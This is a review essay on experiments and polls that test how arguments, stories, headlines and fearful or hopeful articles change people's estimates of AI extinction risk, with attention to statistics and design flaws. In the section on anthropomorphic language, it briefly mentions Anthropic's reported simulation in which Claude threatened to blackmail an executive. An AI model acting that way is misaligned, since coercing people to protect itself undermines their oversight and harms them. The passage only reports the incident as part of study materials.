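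AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small given that people's estimates averaged 24%. If about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The poll is therefore only weak evidence that reading one of these arguments raises estimates.

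In the first poll, each argument had counterarguments underneath. Readers of the second species argument, for instance, also read that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Of the 40 people in that poll, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, but the difference from the main poll is too large to attribute to chance (p ≈ .002).

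An argument followed by an objection can leave people less worried than they were before reading either. This may be because some readers vaguely assume that experts have strong reasons for concern, then lower their estimate of the risk when the reason they read is four lines long and open to an obvious reply. One commenter suggested answering each counterargument in turn, which might cancel most of the counterargument's effect. A campaigner's audience will hear objections anyway, so the arguments would probably have less effect in public than they did in the main poll, which presented them without objections.

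### Which arguments moved people

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand: AI could give some people the power to impose a future others would find catastrophic, it could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and events could move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI systems as powerful new agents came next. Vaguer arguments, such as that AI will have large impacts and large impacts bring large risks, did worse.

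This ranking is very uncertain because only about 45 people read each argument. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for each argument would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the overall average change.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. It cited typical expert estimates of 0.4% to 5%, and a commenter pointed out that most participants had started higher. Their median estimate was 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and gives an expert figure of 5% a quarter of the weight should end up at about 19%. Lowering the estimate is a sensible response, so the result doesn't show that people ignore experts. Citing the mean expert estimate instead of a typical one wouldn't help much. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to a similar question was 16.2%, which is still below 24%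 even though a minority with high estimates pulled it up.

AI Impacts also included a control message, which people read as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates of the risk, ahead of two real arguments, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. People may have meant that they were convinced AI would make music. Either way, people's ratings of how compelling an argument is seem to be a poor guide to whether it changes their estimate of the risk, much as Collins and her colleagues found for vivid messages.

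The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose a button with a range such as 5–25%. People who used the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who used the buttons started with much lower estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. The average effect was only 1.3 points, so a campaign that changed its answer format could easily mistake the resulting difference for a shift in people's views.

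### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a larger change. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered an anonymous survey before and after the event.

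Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The table shows the change by how much people said they had already known about the topic. It leaves out one person who said they had known nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
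|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern makes sense because newcomers had more to learn from the talk. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so the pattern could also arise if people whose views had just changed looked back and decided they had known little. The result for experts is also weak evidence that they differ from people with a great deal of familiarity. If the two groups were equally likely to move up, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten experts did.

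A more serious problem is that the event had no control group. By the paper's calculation, a tendency to move up makes the data 3,734 times as likely as an equal chance of moving either way does. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused the change. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour know which answer he would like, and anonymity only partly removes the pressure to give it. Soares also co-wrote the paper, so he was evaluating how well he had persuaded people.

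The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Attendees also had to answer the question assuming that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who also came to expect governments to step in could raise her answer without changing her estimate of what will actually happen.

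The rise is still worth comparing with the first AI Impacts poll, because both audiences heard counterarguments. At Harvard, the speaker could answer them, which fits the commenter's suggestion, but the two audiences differed in almost every other way.

### A vivid scenario and a reasoned extract

The nearest thing to a direct comparison of a story with an argument about AI risk is a survey of people who work on AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The survey randomly assigned each person one of four readings:

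- an extract by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarising the reasons to worry about AI systems whose goals differ from ours
- an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future
- an extract from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about other technologies
- a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline

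Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They were slightly more concerned on average after reading, but neither this change nor the differences between the readings were statistically significant. People found Russell's extract the most plausible and convincing.

Field suggests that people's views barely moved because they belong to stable and coherent outlooks. A simpler explanation is that the sample was too small to show an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, and the paper doesn't report how many got each text. If they were evenly divided, there were about 22 per group, and a comparison of two groups that size has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2. Even if Russell's readers and Aschenbrenner's had ended up with identical averages, the true difference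 could have been as large as d = 0.6 in either direction. The survey is therefore consistent with a substantial advantage for either the scenario or the argument, or with no difference.

The higher rating for Russell's extract isn't conclusive, for the same reason that people's ratings of the music message were misleading. The readings also differed in author, subject and evidence. Russell wrote a standard AI textbook, and his reputation alone might make AI researchers rate his extract highly.

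Some readers' objections are still useful to a writer. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending a trend line into the future. Experts evidently object to both stories and statistics when they think the underlying reasoning is weak.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that explaining basic concepts should come first. That is sensible advice, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so teaching it to sceptics might not worry them. At Harvard, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the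 talk.

### Alarming headlines and present harms

Critics of warnings about extinction often say that such warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style.

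Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing present harms. In every group of the largest experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests (adjusted p = .051). In the third experiment, people who saw those headlines rated it 0.11 points higher. Averaged equally across the two experiments, the rating was about 0.15 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

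The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers. But the critics also worry about competition for legislators' limited time, research budgets and front-page space. Participants who rate each harm separately can call all of them serious, but a committee with one afternoon for hearings has to choose which to discuss. The word "narratives" in the paper's title could confuse readers, because it refers to competing accounts of what is dangerous about AI, and participants read headlines rather than stories.

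### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student named Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about AI, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or nothing. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, while the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them.

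The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people in each group, that is roughly 27 people against 6, a difference too large to be due to chance. The fearful article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development, although readers found it less credible.

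Fear had no such advantage in building support for regulation. All three articles made readers more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not significant. An automatic summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum wrongly reports that the hopeful article created greater support. Average support was highest among that article's readers, though, and Johanna links this to their stronger belief that regulation would work. This is plausible, because even frightened readers have little reason to support a law they expect to fail. Writers asking for a particular policy should probably describe the danger and also explain how the policy would reduce it.

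The study used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results. For instance, the hopeful article included information about solutions that the fearful one left out. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

### Warnings and wording

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Most of the 815 American participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. For half of these readers, the articles used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and for the other half, phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". The difference in wording had little or no effect on their views.

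Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, which combined extracts from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a news feature on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Because the packet mixed an argument, an expert's personal story and an incident, we can't tell which of them had an effect.

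After reading it, people viewed AI's impact on society less favourably (their average rating fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale) and had less confidence in safety testing (2.17 to 1.85). Surprisingly, they also agreed slightly less with statements about losing control of AI (3.21 to 3.07), though Hou and colleagues class that result as inconclusive.

The fall probably happened because the questions changed. Before reading, participants were asked about mild statements, such as that people may come to rely on AI too much. Afterwards, they were asked about more extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but by 0.35 points among those who read the neutral articles about language models and by only 0.14 among those who read the warnings. The warnings therefore raised concern about losing control by about 0.2 points compared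 with the neutral articles (p ≈ .02 on a rough calculation).

Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their results fit that conclusion, as do Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, in which information persuaded people more than storytelling did. But replacing "think" with "mechanisms" changes the style of a text much less than turning an argument into a story does.

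### What each study compared

| Study | Design | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Before and after, 500 people in the main poll | Ten arguments and a message about music | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Up 1.3 points on average |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Before and after, 89 people | None | Estimated chance of catastrophe if AI companies are unimpeded | Up 6.4 points |
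| Field | Randomised, 87 experts after the reading | Reasoned extract, vivid scenario, older essay, neutral article | Agreement with nine statements | No significant differences |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Randomised, 10,800 people | Headlines on existential risks, present harms or benefits, or none | Ratings of each kind of harm | Existential concern up, no consistent change for present harms |
| Johanna | Randomised, 1,200 people | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article, or none | Perceived risk, support for policies | Fear raised perceived risk most, all three raised support for regulation |
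| Hou and colleagues | Randomised, 815 people | Human-like or neutral wording, and a packet of warnings | Views of AI | Little effect of wording, less favourable views after the warnings |

None of these studies compares a story with an argument that has the same content. Field's survey comes closest in form, but its scenario and its reasoned extract make different claims. Hou and colleagues kept the content nearly the same across their two wordings, but both versions were explanatory articles.

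A matched argument and story would not be hard to write. One of the ten arguments is that competition can push well-meaning people into strategies that endanger everyone, and that AI will intensify this competition. The story could follow the heads of two AI companies, each of whom releases a system they don't trust because they expect the other to do it first. Both versions should give the same reasons and end with the same catastrophe, and a third group could read the message about music as a control. As with the town's two leaflets, detecting a difference of d = 0.1 would take about 1,600 people per version.
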